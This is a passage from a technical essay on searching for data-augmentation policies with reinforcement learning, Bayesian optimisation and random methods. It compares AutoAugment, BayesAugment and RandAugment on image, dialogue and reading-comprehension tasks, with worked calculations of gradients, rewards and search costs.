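One of these larger networks had an error of 3.9% with standard alterations. Adding Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, reduced the error to 3.1%, and adding the learned policy as well reduced it to 2.6%. Cubuk and colleagues also tried 20 random policies, which averaged 3.1%. Their procedure included Cutout, so the random policies apparently added nothing to it, and the 0.5-point gain came from the search. When they kept the learned operations but randomised the probabilities and strengths, the error was 3.0%, so the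 choice of operations alone helped little.

The best policy also depended on the data. Colour inversion was common in good policies for house numbers, where only the contrast between a digit and its background matters, but it almost never appeared in good policies for CIFAR-10.

These controls are good evidence that searching helps, but they don't show that the search needs reinforcement learning. Cubuk and colleagues chose reinforcement learning "out of convenience" and expected evolutionary methods or an improved random search to do just as well.

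*Automatically Learning Data Augmentation Policies for Dialogue Tasks* (Niu and Bansal, 2019) adapted the method to text. The task model writes replies in technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The controller chooses among 12 operations that imitate careless typing or vary the wording, such as swapping words, dropping common words, adding grammar mistakes and paraphrasing. A policy has four sub-policies of two operations each, and each operation has a maximum number of changes (1 to 4) and one of ten probabilities of being applied. The controller therefore makes 24 decisions per policy, which allows about 2.8 × 10²¹ policies.

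To save time, Niu and Bansal started each trial from a model already trained on unaltered chats and trained it for one more pass through the data. They had found that AutoAugment's shortcut, many passes over a small sample, lowered performance on their task. The search took three days on six GPUs.

Replies received two F1 scores, one for technical verbs such as "boot" (Activity F1) and one for technical nouns such as "root" (Entity F1). The reward was Activity F1 + (5.94 / 3.52) × Entity F1. The unaugmented model had an Activity F1 of 5.94 and an Entity F1 of 3.52, so both terms start at 5.94 and neither dominates.

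| Training | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Manual policy, each operation in turn | 6.53 | 3.79 |
| Learned policy | 7.02 | 4.00 |

All the scores are low because a support question can have many good replies that share no technical words with the reference. The learned policy beat the manual one on both measures with less training. It had one pass in total, while the manual policy had one pass for each of five broad types of operation.

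Human judges gave the learned policy weaker support. In 100 comparisons, they preferred its reply 43 times and the manual policy's 30 times, with 27 ties. If the judges had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. Their preference for it over the unaugmented model was clearer, at 48 to 29.

Unlike Cubuk and colleagues, Niu and Bansal did not compare their learned policy with random ones, so its advantage may come from variety rather than from anything the controller learned. They point out that all three of their best policies include random word swaps, which had also worked well in earlier research. But a policy with eight operations drawn at random from 12 would include word swaps about half the time, so three random policies would all include them about one time in eight. They also built a controller that bases its choice on each chat, and its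 results were similar.

### The choices in reading comprehension

For question answering, each sub-policy combines three choices:

- **A distractor method:** AddSentDiverse, AddKSentDiverse, AddAnswerPosition, InvalidateAnswer or none (5 options).
- **A paraphrase method:** PerturbAnswer, PerturbQuestion or none (3 options).
- **A probability:** one of six evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 (6 options).

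This gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 sub-policies. Each policy contains three sub-policies, so there are 90³ = 729,000 policies. Maharana and Bansal chose three as a compromise between the size of the search and the quality of the result.

Many of the 729,000 policies are duplicates. The order of the sub-policies makes no difference, and a sub-policy does nothing if its probability is 0 or if both of its methods are "none". Only 71 sub-policies have distinct effects, made up of 14 combinations of methods at five nonzero probabilities, plus doing nothing. They form 62,196 distinct policies. Testing all of them is still infeasible because each requires a training run. The controller's search took more than 1,000 rounds.

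To apply a policy, the program picks one of the three sub-policies at random for each training example and applies it with the stated probability. It keeps the original example and adds at most one perturbed copy, whereas AutoAugment replaces the original image with the altered one for that step of training. Because the original stays in the data, the controller sets how much perturbed data is added as well as the mixture, as in the policy it found for SQuAD.

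| Sub-policy | Probability if picked | Share of examples that gain such a copy |
|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse, no paraphrase | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| InvalidateAnswer, no paraphrase | 0.4 | 13.3% |
| AddAnswerPosition, no paraphrase | 0.2 | 6.7% |

The shares add up to a dose of 0.27, about a quarter of the uniform mixture's, so comparing the two mixtures does not hold the dose constant.

The controller that produces these policies is a small network, a single LSTM (long short-term memory) cell with 100 hidden units. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. For each of the three sub-policies, the controller outputs a probability for every distractor option, every paraphrase option and every probability level. It then samples one of each, making nine decisions per policy.

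The task model also has to be small because it trains again in every round. Maharana and Bansal used DistilRoBERTa, which has 40% fewer parameters than RoBERTa-base and scores 73.29 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, about 8 points below the larger model. As in the dialogue work, each trial starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) already trained on unaltered SQuAD, and fine-tunes it for two epochs (full passes) on the augmented data. The reward therefore measures what a policy adds to a trained model. After the search, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on data from the winning policy.

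### How one score changes the controller

A program can train the task model by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. It can't train the controller this way, because the controller's choices are discrete and its reward is available only after a whole training run. No formula connects the decision to use InvalidateAnswer to the final F1.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of learning rules for this situation and named it REINFORCE. The rules need only the reward and the probabilities with which the network made its choices. Let θ be the controller's weights, a₁ to a_T its choices and R the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R]. Its gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest, is

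∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)]

The term ∇ log P(aₜ | …) is the direction to move the weights to make choice aₜ more likely, and the sum adds these directions over all T choices. The baseline b is an estimate of the reward an ordinary policy would get. The update makes the sampled choices more likely if their reward is above b and less likely if it is below. In practice, an average over a few sampled policies approximates the expectation E.

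For example, to choose a distractor method, the controller gives each method i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If it chooses method k, the derivative of log pₖ is 1 − pₖ with respect to zₖ and −pᵢ with respect to each other logit zᵢ.

Suppose the five options are equally likely, each with p = 0.2, and the controller samples AddSentDiverse. The task model trained with this policy gets a reward of 0.816, and the baseline is 0.810. (These rewards are for illustration. DistilRoBERTa's would be lower.) The difference is 0.006, so the gradient is 0.006 × 0.8 = 0.0048 for AddSentDiverse and 0.006 × (−0.2) = −0.0012 for each of the other four options. With a step size of 1, the probability of AddSentDiverse rises from 20% to about 20.1%.

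The table repeats the calculation for a lower reward and for updates without a baseline.

| Reward | Baseline | Gradient for the chosen option | Gradient for each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.816 | 0.810 | +0.0048 | −0.0012 |
| 0.804 | 0.810 | −0.0048 | +0.0012 |
| 0.816 | None | +0.6528 | −0.1632 |
| 0.804 | None | +0.6432 | −0.1608 |

Without a baseline, both rewards raise the chosen option's probability by nearly the same large amount. The better option would still end up more probable on average, but the two updates differ by less than 2% of their size, and which option happens to be sampled first strongly affects the result.

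Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. Suppose every policy earned the same reward c, and the controller had a one-in-five chance of picking a given option. That option's logit would get a gradient of 0.8c when the controller picked it and −0.2c when it did not. These average to zero over many choices, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the average gradient. The same holds for any baseline that does not depend on the current choice.

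Zoph and Le, Cubuk and colleagues, and Niu and Bansal all used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. With AutoAugment's weight of 0.95, the new baseline is 0.95 times the old one plus 0.05 times the latest reward. In the example, it would rise from 0.810 to 0.8103. As the controller improves, the baseline rises, so a score that was once above it may later fall below it.

Learning is slow partly because all nine decisions share a single reward. If a policy combines a helpful use of InvalidateAnswer with a harmful paraphrase, both get the same reward, and the controller needs many more samples to separate their effects. Williams found this form of REINFORCE, with one reward at the end of a series of choices, "especially slow".

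F1 also varies between training runs even when the policy is the same. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and one distractor method is truly 0.3 points better than another. A conventional statistical test (5% significance, 80% power) would need about 44 runs of each method to detect the difference, even with all other choices fixed. A controller that samples 1,000 policies can find large effects, but it has little chance of ranking similar policies correctly.

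### What the reward should measure

REINFORCE trains the controller to increase its expected reward, so the main design decision is what to reward. Maharana and Bansal used F1 on unaltered development questions. This reward did not measure robustness, even though the perturbations were built to test it, so a policy that made the model much better at ignoring distractors but left its clean F1 unchanged would earn no extra reward. The SQuAD policy, which has a low dose of adversarial data and no paraphrases, is what one might expect from this reward.

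The search for out-of-domain accuracy still trained on SQuAD but measured the reward on development questions from NewsQA or TriviaQA. The learned policies changed considerably. The one for NewsQA has a dose of 0.47 and uses PerturbAnswer in all three sub-policies. The one for TriviaQA has a dose of 0.83 and relies on inserted distractors, with a paraphrase in two of the three sub-policies. Two of its listed probabilities, 0.7 and 0.9, are not among the six evenly spaced levels, so either that search used other levels or the list contains an error. Only one policy was published for each target, so some of these differences may be luck.

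A reward could include robustness directly:

reward = (1 − w) × clean F1 + w × mean attack F1

Here w is the weight on attacks, between 0 and 1. Maharana and Bansal did not train a controller on a reward like this, but their published scores can illustrate how it would behave. Averaged over the six perturbations, RoBERTa-base scores 62.19 F1 without augmentation and 76.06 after training on the uniform mixture. On clean data, the corresponding scores are 81.17 and 78.83. The table is calculated from these four scores.

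| Weight on attacks | Reward without augmentation | Reward with the uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.17 | 78.83 |
| 0.1 | 79.27 | 78.55 |
| 0.2 | 77.37 | 78.28 |
| 0.5 | 71.68 | 77.44 |

Compared with no augmentation, the uniform mixture loses 2.34 points on clean questions and gains 13.87 on attacks. If the reward gives attacks weight w and clean questions weight 1 − w, the two options have equal rewards when 2.34 × (1 − w) = 13.87 × w, so w is about 0.14. Above that weight, the uniform mixture has the higher reward. Maharana and Bansal's reward sets w to 0, so it ranks the uniform mixture below no augmentation.

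If perturbed questions make up a fraction w of those the model will face, and all six kinds are equally common, this reward equals the model's expected F1 in use. By this measure, the unaugmented model is better than the uniform mixture when one question in ten is perturbed but worse when one in five is, and a good learned policy would beat both.

An average can hide a very low score on one attack, so the reward could instead use the lowest attack score. PerturbQuestion has the lowest score both before and after training, and its gain is larger than the average gain, which would lower the break-even weight to about 12%. But this reward would concentrate the search on reworded questions, some of which are probably broken.

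The attacks used to compute the reward also need to differ from those in the training data. If both come from the same generator, the controller can earn a high reward by only teaching the task model to recognise that generator's sentences, as happened with AddSent. Distractors written by a person, or by a program with different rules, would be a better test. Adding attacks to the reward takes little compute because it requires more scoring but no more training. *AROID* (2023) learns an augmentation policy for images, with the stated aim of improving robustness on new ones.

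The scale of the reward also matters. Zoph and Le cubed the validation accuracy before passing it to the controller, which makes differences among good networks count for more than differences among poor ones. Cubing widens the gap between 0.810 and 0.816 from 0.006 to 0.012, but shrinks a gap of the same size near 0.5 to about 0.005. In Williams's experience, REINFORCE often needed a carefully chosen reward, because the obvious ones tended to have "severe false maxima", where the search gets stuck on a poor solution.

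### How the search can fail

The controller may collapse onto one option, giving it a probability of nearly 1 before trying the alternatives enough. Once an option's probability p is close to 1, the controller rarely samples anything else, and its updates shrink towards zero because 1 − p is close to zero. Williams compares this to a random walk that ends when it reaches either of two barriers. The walk sometimes ends at the wrong barrier, even if each step is more likely to go towards the right one. The risk is greatest when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, because every sampled option then becomes more likely.

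Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ for a set of probabilities, is a useful measure of collapse. It is 1.61 for five equally likely options and 0.22 if one option has 96% and the other four have 1% each. A sharp fall in entropy early in the search, while rewards are still changing, is a warning sign. Williams reports that adding an entropy term to the reward helped on some tasks. Cubuk and colleagues did this with a weight of 0.00001. Even if all 30 AutoAugment decisions were completely random, their summed entropy would add less than 0.001 to the reward, so the term can only matter when rewards are nearly equal.

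Concentrating on one option may also be correct. The controller's NewsQA policy includes PerturbAnswer in every sub-policy, which could reflect a real benefit or early luck. Repeating the search from different random starting weights would help distinguish the two, because a real benefit should reappear.

Choosing the policy with the highest development-set score can overfit the development set. The scores are noisy, so the highest of many is partly luck, as it is in hyperparameter tuning. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 F1 points, the best of 1,000 equally good policies would score about 1.6 points above the average. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) defines overtuning as aggressive optimisation of noisy validation scores that selects a setting that does worse on new data.

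If the winning policy's score drops when the model is retrained with a new random seed or tested on new questions, the search probably chose that policy by luck. Maharana and Bansal split SQuAD's official development set at random into one part for rewards and another for the final test. The final score therefore comes from questions the search didn't use, but the search can still choose the wrong policy. A better way to choose would be to retrain the model several times with each of the ten or so best policies and compare their average scores. AutoAugment combines its five best policies, which makes the result less dependent on one lucky run.

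**Policies that do not carry over to the larger model.** The controller learns what helps DistilRoBERTa, which may not be what helps the final model, RoBERTa-base. In *RandAugment*, a study of image augmentation, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of augmentation, and averaged each result over 20 runs. The best strength increased with the width of the network. It also increased with the number of training images, which surprised them because small datasets are usually thought to need more augmentation. A search with a small network and few images is therefore likely to choose augmentation that is too weak for the full task.

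If text behaves the same way, a policy chosen for DistilRoBERTa would perturb too little for RoBERTa-base. That is only a guess, because the strength of an image distortion differs from the number of perturbed copies, and both language models have already learned from large amounts of text. A policy can still help a model that it doesn't match perfectly. The policy that AutoAugment found with a small network and 4,000 images lowered the error of a much stronger network on the full CIFAR-10 from 2.3% with Cutout to 1.5%.

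Before a long search, one could test whether the small model ranks policies the way the larger model does. This would mean choosing about ten policies with widely varying amounts of adversarial data, training both models with each, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings largely agree, the small model is a reasonable stand-in. If they don't, further search will only tune the policy to the small model.

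## Searching for a mixture without reinforcement learning

The controller's nine decisions share a single reward, so one can treat them as one choice of hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone fixes before training because training can't adjust them. Engineers already have methods for tuning them when each test is slow and noisy.

### BayesAugment

Maharana and Bansal built a second search, BayesAugment, on this idea. Its policy is a list of twelve probabilities, each between 0 and 1, rather than a set of sub-policies. Six are for the single perturbations, and six are for pairs that combine AddSentDiverse, AddKSentDiverse or AddAnswerPosition with one of the two paraphrase methods. All twelve can be active at once, whereas the controller's policies have at most three entries.

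REINFORCE uses each reward for one update and then discards it. BayesAugment keeps every result and fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the F1 of untested policies. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar policies get similar scores. For any policy x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near tested policies and large far from them. The next policy to test is the one with the highest upper confidence bound:

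U(x) = μ(x) + κ × s(x)

The constant κ sets how much the search favours uncertain policies over ones that already look good.

Suppose the search has tested one policy, which scored y = 81.5 F1. Before any tests, the surrogate expected m = 81.0 for every policy, with variance v = 1. The noise between training runs has variance σ² = 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5). If ρ is the assumed correlation between a new policy's score and the tested policy's score, the surrogate predicts

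μ = m + ρ × v / (v + σ²) × (y − m)

s² = v × (1 − ρ² × v / (v + σ²))

Candidate A closely resembles the tested policy (ρ = 0.9), and candidate B is very different from it (ρ = 0.1). The bounds below use κ = 2.

| | Predicted F1 | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the next trial | 81.36 | 0.59 | 82.55 |
| B, before the next trial | 81.04 | 1.00 | 83.03 |
| A, after B scores 80.4 | 81.35 | 0.59 | 82.53 |
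| B, after B scores 80.4 | 80.53 | 0.45 | 81.42 |

A has the higher predicted score, but the search tests B first because B's score could be much higher than predicted. If κ were below about 0.8, the search would have chosen A first. When B scores poorly, its bound falls and A becomes the better choice. The last two rows use the same formulas with a matrix of correlations between policies, and assume a correlation of 0.1 between A and B.

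Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that, under certain assumptions about the function, the average gap between this rule's choices and the best possible choice shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows. That guarantee is for the long run, but BayesAugment runs only 100 trials, and there would be 4,096 policies even if each of the twelve probabilities could only be 0 or 1. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) analyses the case where there are too few trials to find the true optimum. The realistic aim is a good policy rather than the best one, and success depends on whether similar mixtures produce similar scores.

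To show that 100 trials were enough, Maharana and Bansal plotted the distance between successive choices for one of the twelve probabilities. The distance shrank over the search, which shows that the optimiser was converging, but the plot would look the same if it had converged too early on a mediocre policy.

The policies themselves are better evidence.

| Reward measured on | Perturbations with a probability above 0 |
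|---|---|
| SQuAD | InvalidateAnswer 1.0, PerturbAnswer 0.61, AddSentDiverse 0.29 |
| NewsQA | AddSentDiverse 1.0, AddSentDiverse with PerturbAnswer 1.0, AddAnswerPosition with PerturbAnswer 1.0, PerturbAnswer 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | All twelve, from 0.12 to 1.0 |

The controller had also given InvalidateAnswer the largest share for SQuAD, relied on PerturbAnswer for NewsQA and used distractors heavily for TriviaQA. Two different searches are unlikely to agree this much by chance. They differ in some details; for example, the controller's SQuAD policy has no paraphrases. I would also be wary of the exact values. In the NewsQA policy, eleven of the twelve probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, and this kind of search tends to choose extreme settings because they are far from anything it has tested.

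It is also unclear how many adversarial copies the policy adds. For each training example, the program samples one of the twelve combinations, and Maharana and Bansal say that the chance of adding no copy is "relatively low". If the program picked all twelve equally often and then applied the listed probability, the SQuAD policy would add a copy to 16% of examples. If it uses the probabilities as weights, every example gets a copy, with 53% of the copies using InvalidateAnswer, 32% PerturbAnswer and 15% AddSentDiverse. The second reading fits their description better. Under that reading, the policy would add nearly four times as many copies as the controller's SQuAD policy, and only the ratios between the twelve probabilities would matter.

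### What the cost comparison can show

Maharana and Bansal report that BayesAugment used 10% of the controller's GPU resources. The time per trial in this table is calculated from their figures and assumes exactly 1,000 and 100 trials.

| | Controller | BayesAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | More than 1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Total time | Up to 5–6 days | 36–48 hours on two 1080 Ti GPUs |
| Time per trial | 7–9 minutes | 22–29 minutes |
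| Task model in the search | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
| Search space | Three sub-policies, six probability levels | Twelve probabilities, any value from 0 to 1 |

The controller also needed many more days to tune its settings. Excluding that tuning, BayesAugment took about 2.5 to 4 times less time, so the 10% figure matches the number of trials better than the elapsed time. The figure could also be right for GPU hours if the controller ran on five to eight GPUs, but the comparison gives a GPU count only for BayesAugment.

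*A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) divides these methods into three parts: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function, which scores each policy. The controller and BayesAugment differ in all three, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the saving comes from the Gaussian process. A simpler list of settings might have helped the controller too.

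BayesAugment's small number of trials also makes it practical to search with RoBERTa-base itself, so the policy doesn't have to transfer from a smaller model. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of sonar images, shows how badly a policy can transfer between models. Its greedy search tested each augmentation alone, kept the best, then tested each remaining one alongside it, and so on. The resulting four-part policy raised SWIN's average precision from 74.82 to 86.33. With a ResNet, the same policy reached only 28.01, compared with 44.55 for the best single augmentation. SWIN and ResNet differ more than DistilRoBERTa and RoBERTa-base do, but the result is a good reason to search with the final model where possible.

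The obvious missing control is random search, which would draw 100 policies at random, train a model with each and keep the best. This would take as much compute as BayesAugment. The chance that at least one of n random policies is among the best fraction q of all policies is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 100 trials, it is 99.4% for the top 5% and 63% for the top 1%, regardless of the number of perturbations. Noise makes the best policy hard to recognise, but BayesAugment has the same problem. BayesAugment would have to beat random search with the same task model and search space to justify using a surrogate.

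### A schedule instead of a fixed policy

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, reduced the cost of image search by adjusting the policy while the networks train:

1. Sixteen copies of a small network train in parallel. All augmentation probabilities and strengths start at zero.
2. Every three epochs, each network in the bottom quarter copies the weights and augmentation settings of a network in the top quarter.
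3. The program changes the copied settings at random. Each has a 20% chance of getting a completely new value and otherwise moves by up to three steps.

The method produces a schedule with a policy for each epoch, and researchers can reuse the schedule to train larger networks. It takes little compute because no network has to restart training. To judge a fixed policy, however, researchers have to train a network almost to the end, because augmentation has most of its effect late in training.

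On CIFAR-10, the schedule gave an error of 1.46%, compared with 1.48% for AutoAugment. The search took 5 GPU hours and AutoAugment's took 5,000, although on different types of GPU. Ho and colleagues also trained 250 networks with random policies and 250 with random schedules. They estimated that matching one search with 16 networks would take more than 250 random trials, so the search was clearly more efficient than random trials here.

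Whether the order of the schedule matters is less clear. For one network, the full schedule gave an average error of 2.58% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Using only its final policy throughout gave 2.76%, and mixing all its policies together gave 2.89%. Keeping each policy's duration but shuffling their order gave 2.66%, which is close to the original. These three alternatives had only one run each. For the strongest network, the final policy alone gave 1.55%, compared with 1.46% for the schedule, so the final policy alone provided most of the benefit.

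The method is awkward for question answering because Maharana and Bansal's trials last only two epochs, which is shorter than the interval between exchanges. A text version would need to compare models about every tenth of an epoch, when their F1 scores may still differ mostly by chance. The method would suit a long training run better than a short fine-tuning run. A schedule could start with single distractors and add paraphrases later, but no results for such a schedule exist yet in reading comprehension.

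### Almost no search

*RandAugment* reduces the search to two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program picks N of 14 operations at random, with equal probability, and applies them all at strength M. A researcher tries a few values of N and M on the full task and keeps the best pair. Cubuk and colleagues tried five settings for CIFAR-10 and eight for CIFAR-100.

| Task | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
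|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet (accuracy) | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 (accuracy) | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Object detection, ResNet-101 (average precision) | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with 4,000 images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 (accuracy) | 83.5 | 87.7 | 86.8 |

RandAugment matched or beat the learned policy in the first three rows and fell slightly behind in the last two. For object detection, AutoAugment's search used about 15,000 GPU hours, while RandAugment's took six trials. When Cubuk and colleagues let the program learn the probability of each operation, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4% on the 4,000-image task, but only from 97.3% to 97.4% on the full dataset.

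*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) interprets RandAugment as evidence that a diverse set of operations matters more than a sophisticated search. It also describes TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image without any search. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025), however, still describes a performance gap between methods with and without a search, and proposes to narrow it by adjusting the augmentation to each image.

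Sampling with equal probabilities worked less well for reading comprehension, where the uniform mixture lowered clean F1. One difference is that RandAugment has a magnitude setting, M, that can be lowered when images become too distorted. Maharana and Bansal did not copy RandAugment directly because text has no general measure of distortion. A program can rotate an image by 5 or 25 degrees, but it can only delete an answer sentence or keep it.

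Some text perturbations have a natural scale, but the scales don't match. One could count distractors for AddSentDiverse and replaced words for PerturbAnswer, but there is no obvious way to equate the two counts. Even distractors differ in effect, since a second lowers the unaugmented RoBERTa model's F1 by another 20.19 points and a third by only 1.82. A single setting of "5 out of 10" would therefore mean something different for each perturbation. The nearest equivalent of RandAugment is the uniform mixture with a tuned dose, because the dose means the same thing for every perturbation.

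### Searched and random policies for text

A common scale for strength is easier to define when every operation edits words. *Text AutoAugment* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines strength as the share of words edited, from 0 to 0.5. The task was text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A policy has eight operations, each with a type (such as deleting words or replacing them with synonyms), a probability and a strength. The program applies two of the eight to each text.

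Their search builds a different kind of surrogate. It sorts past policies into a well-performing group and the rest, and estimates how common each setting is in each group. It next tests a policy x with a high ratio l(x) / g(x), where l(x) is the estimated density of x among the good policies and g(x) is its estimated density among the rest. This works well when policies combine categories and numbers, such as an operation's type and its strength.

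With only 80 to 200 labelled training texts, the learned policies raised BERT's average accuracy from 56.14% to 64.89%. The best competing method, translation into German and back, reached 62.55%. A search of 200 trials took about 4.24 GPU hours, because training on so few texts is fast. When Ren and colleagues applied the learned policies to the full datasets, average accuracy rose by only 0.38 points, from 79.77% to 80.15%. SQuAD is closer in size to the full datasets, so the smaller gain is the better guide to what this kind of editing could do on SQuAD.

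Ren and colleagues also ran the comparison that BayesAugment lacks, at least in part. They drew a new random policy for each text, without any search, and tested it on six small or unbalanced training sets. The average accuracies, including the unaugmented average calculated from their results, were:

- **No augmentation:** 56.3%
- **Random policies:** 63.8%
- **Learned policies:** 66.5%

Random policies thus gave about three-quarters of the total gain, and the search added 2.7 points. (The paper's text gives the difference as 1.92%, which doesn't match its table.) The search improved all six results, five of them by a statistically significant margin. This is decent evidence that search can help with text, though people had already limited the strengths to a sensible range, which helped the random policies somewhat. The experiment also doesn't compare the search with the best of 200 random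 policies, which would be a harder baseline.

In a more recent comparison, random combinations did better than searched policies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, edited each question in five ways, gave all five versions to a language model and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. They measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. Random combinations in the style of RandAugment had an average error of 20.05, compared with 23.72 for policies from Text AutoAugment's search, and had the lower error in seven of nine pairings of model and dataset.

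Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, since a learned policy repeats the same few combinations. But much of the gap comes from arithmetic problems, where one careless edit can change the answer. Without those problems, the gap shrinks from 3.7 points to about 1.8. The random method was also tuned over nine settings of N and M. No model was trained on the edited questions, so the result is little evidence of which policy produces better training data. It does show that a learned policy can lose to a lightly tuned random one on language tasks.

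### When a search is worth its cost

The time a search takes is roughly the number of training runs multiplied by the time per run. The table compares run times of 25 minutes, which is close to BayesAugment's time per trial, and 10 hours, which might apply to a larger model. Its figures are for runs done one after another.

| Search | Runs | At 25 minutes per run | At 10 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
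| Uniform mixture at five doses | 5 | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Population of 16 models | 16 | 7 hours | 7 days |
| Greedy search, four steps through six perturbations | 18 | 8 hours | 8 days |
| Every combination of six perturbations, on or off | 63 | 26 hours | 26 days |
| BayesAugment or random search | 100 | 42 hours | 6 weeks |
| Controller | 1,000 | 17 days | 14 months |

With three or four perturbations, there are at most 15 combinations to switch on, so a researcher can try them all. With six, a greedy search is a reasonable start, but it can miss perturbations that only work together, as InvalidateAnswer and AddSentDiverse might. A dozen perturbations with separate probabilities give too many mixtures to enumerate, so BayesAugment makes most sense there, provided a run takes minutes rather than hours. Random search should run alongside it at least once, since it takes no more compute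 per trial and is much easier to run in parallel.

The controller is hard to justify for a problem of this size. It makes more sense when runs are short enough to allow many thousands of trials, because the standard calculations for a Gaussian process grow with the cube of the number of trials. When one run takes 10 hours, even BayesAugment needs a lot of compute, which is probably better used to train a few uniform mixtures at different doses, repeating each several times to average out the noise.

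## How much learned policies gain over the fixed mixture

A learned policy should be compared with both the uniform mixture and training without augmentation. Beating the uniform mixture would show that choosing the perturbations works better than giving them equal shares. But a policy can do that just because it harms performance less, so it must also beat unaugmented training to show that the augmentation was worth doing. Maharana and Bansal ran their comparison in 2020 with RoBERTa-base, which is very small by current standards, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to newer models.

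### Clean questions

The table gives F1 on test questions that the searches did not use. In each column, the training and test questions come from the same dataset.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 80.64 | 57.02 |
| Uniform mixture | 78.42 | 57.21 |
| Controller's policy | 81.06 | 59.09 |
| BayesAugment's policy | 80.88 | 57.63 |

On SQuAD, the controller's policy beat the uniform mixture by 2.64 points and BayesAugment's policy beat it by 2.46. Most of these gains made up for the uniform mixture itself, which had lowered the score by 2.22 points compared with no augmentation. Over no augmentation, the controller gained 0.42 points and BayesAugment gained 0.24. These are very small improvements in clean accuracy, but the policies are still useful if they also make the model more robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions.

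On NewsQA, the uniform mixture did no harm, and the controller's policy scored 2.07 F1 points higher than no augmentation. The model gave exactly matching answers about as often (EM rose from 45.29 to 45.49), but its other answers shared more words with the reference. The average F1 of those other answers rose from 21.4 to 24.9, calculated as 100 × (F1 − EM) / (100 − EM) because every exact match scores 100 on F1.

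This could have happened because the model found the right part of the article more often but still got the ends of the span wrong. It may instead have returned longer answers, which are more likely to include some of the right words, or abstained less often on answerable questions, earning partial credit where it used to get zero. The average answer length and the number of abstentions would show which. The gain could be real for someone who wants to be pointed to the right sentence, but there was almost none for someone who needs the exact name or number.

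### Questions from other sources and in other languages

Maharana and Bansal measured out-of-domain accuracy by training on SQuAD and testing on NewsQA and TriviaQA. The table shows how many F1 points each search gained over the uniform mixture.

| Search | Tested on NewsQA | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | +0.52 | +0.05 |
| BayesAugment | +2.65 | +3.16 |

The controller's TriviaQA policy beat the uniform mixture by only 0.05 points. BayesAugment did much better, and these are its largest gains over the uniform mixture.

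The two searches also differed in their task models, their search spaces and probably their doses, so the difference can't be credited to Bayesian optimisation itself. The ranking reverses on clean NewsQA questions, where the controller's policy was 1.46 points ahead. Together, the clean and out-of-domain results don't show that either search is better in general.

These results are also not strictly out-of-domain. The training questions came from SQuAD, but both searches chose their policies by scoring models on labelled questions from the target dataset, which the uniform mixture did not use. A researcher who has those questions could also use them to choose the dose of a uniform mixture, to decide when to stop training, or as training data. A few thousand real news questions might well help a SQuAD model more than any choice of distractors. Without one of these controls, we can't tell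 how much of the 2.65 and 3.16 point gains comes from a better mixture and how much comes from seeing the target data.

Maharana and Bansal also tested German, Russian and Turkish, and reported significant improvements from adversarial training with learned policies. These tests use XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions on 240 SQuAD passages, professionally translated into other languages. The passages are still the same kind of Wikipedia text, so the tests measure only a change of language.

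XQuAD is also small, with 1,190 questions. Suppose two models get different results on one question in ten, and each difference is worth the full 100 points. The standard deviation of the difference per question is then 100 × √0.1, or 31.6 points. The standard error is 31.6 / √1,190, or 0.92 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.8 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each passage has about five questions and a model that misreads a passage may get several wrong. Cross-lingual gains of one or two points would therefore need support from more languages or a larger test set.

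### Perturbed questions

Only BayesAugment's learned policies have published scores for adversarial robustness. The table gives average F1 over the six perturbations on SQuAD and the share of the uniform mixture's improvement that each policy kept.

| Training | Mean F1 on six attacks | Share of the uniform mixture's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 62.19 | 0% |
| Uniform mixture | 76.06 | 100% |
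| BayesAugment, higher-scoring policy | 75.24 | 94% |
| BayesAugment, lower-scoring policy | 74.00 | 85% |

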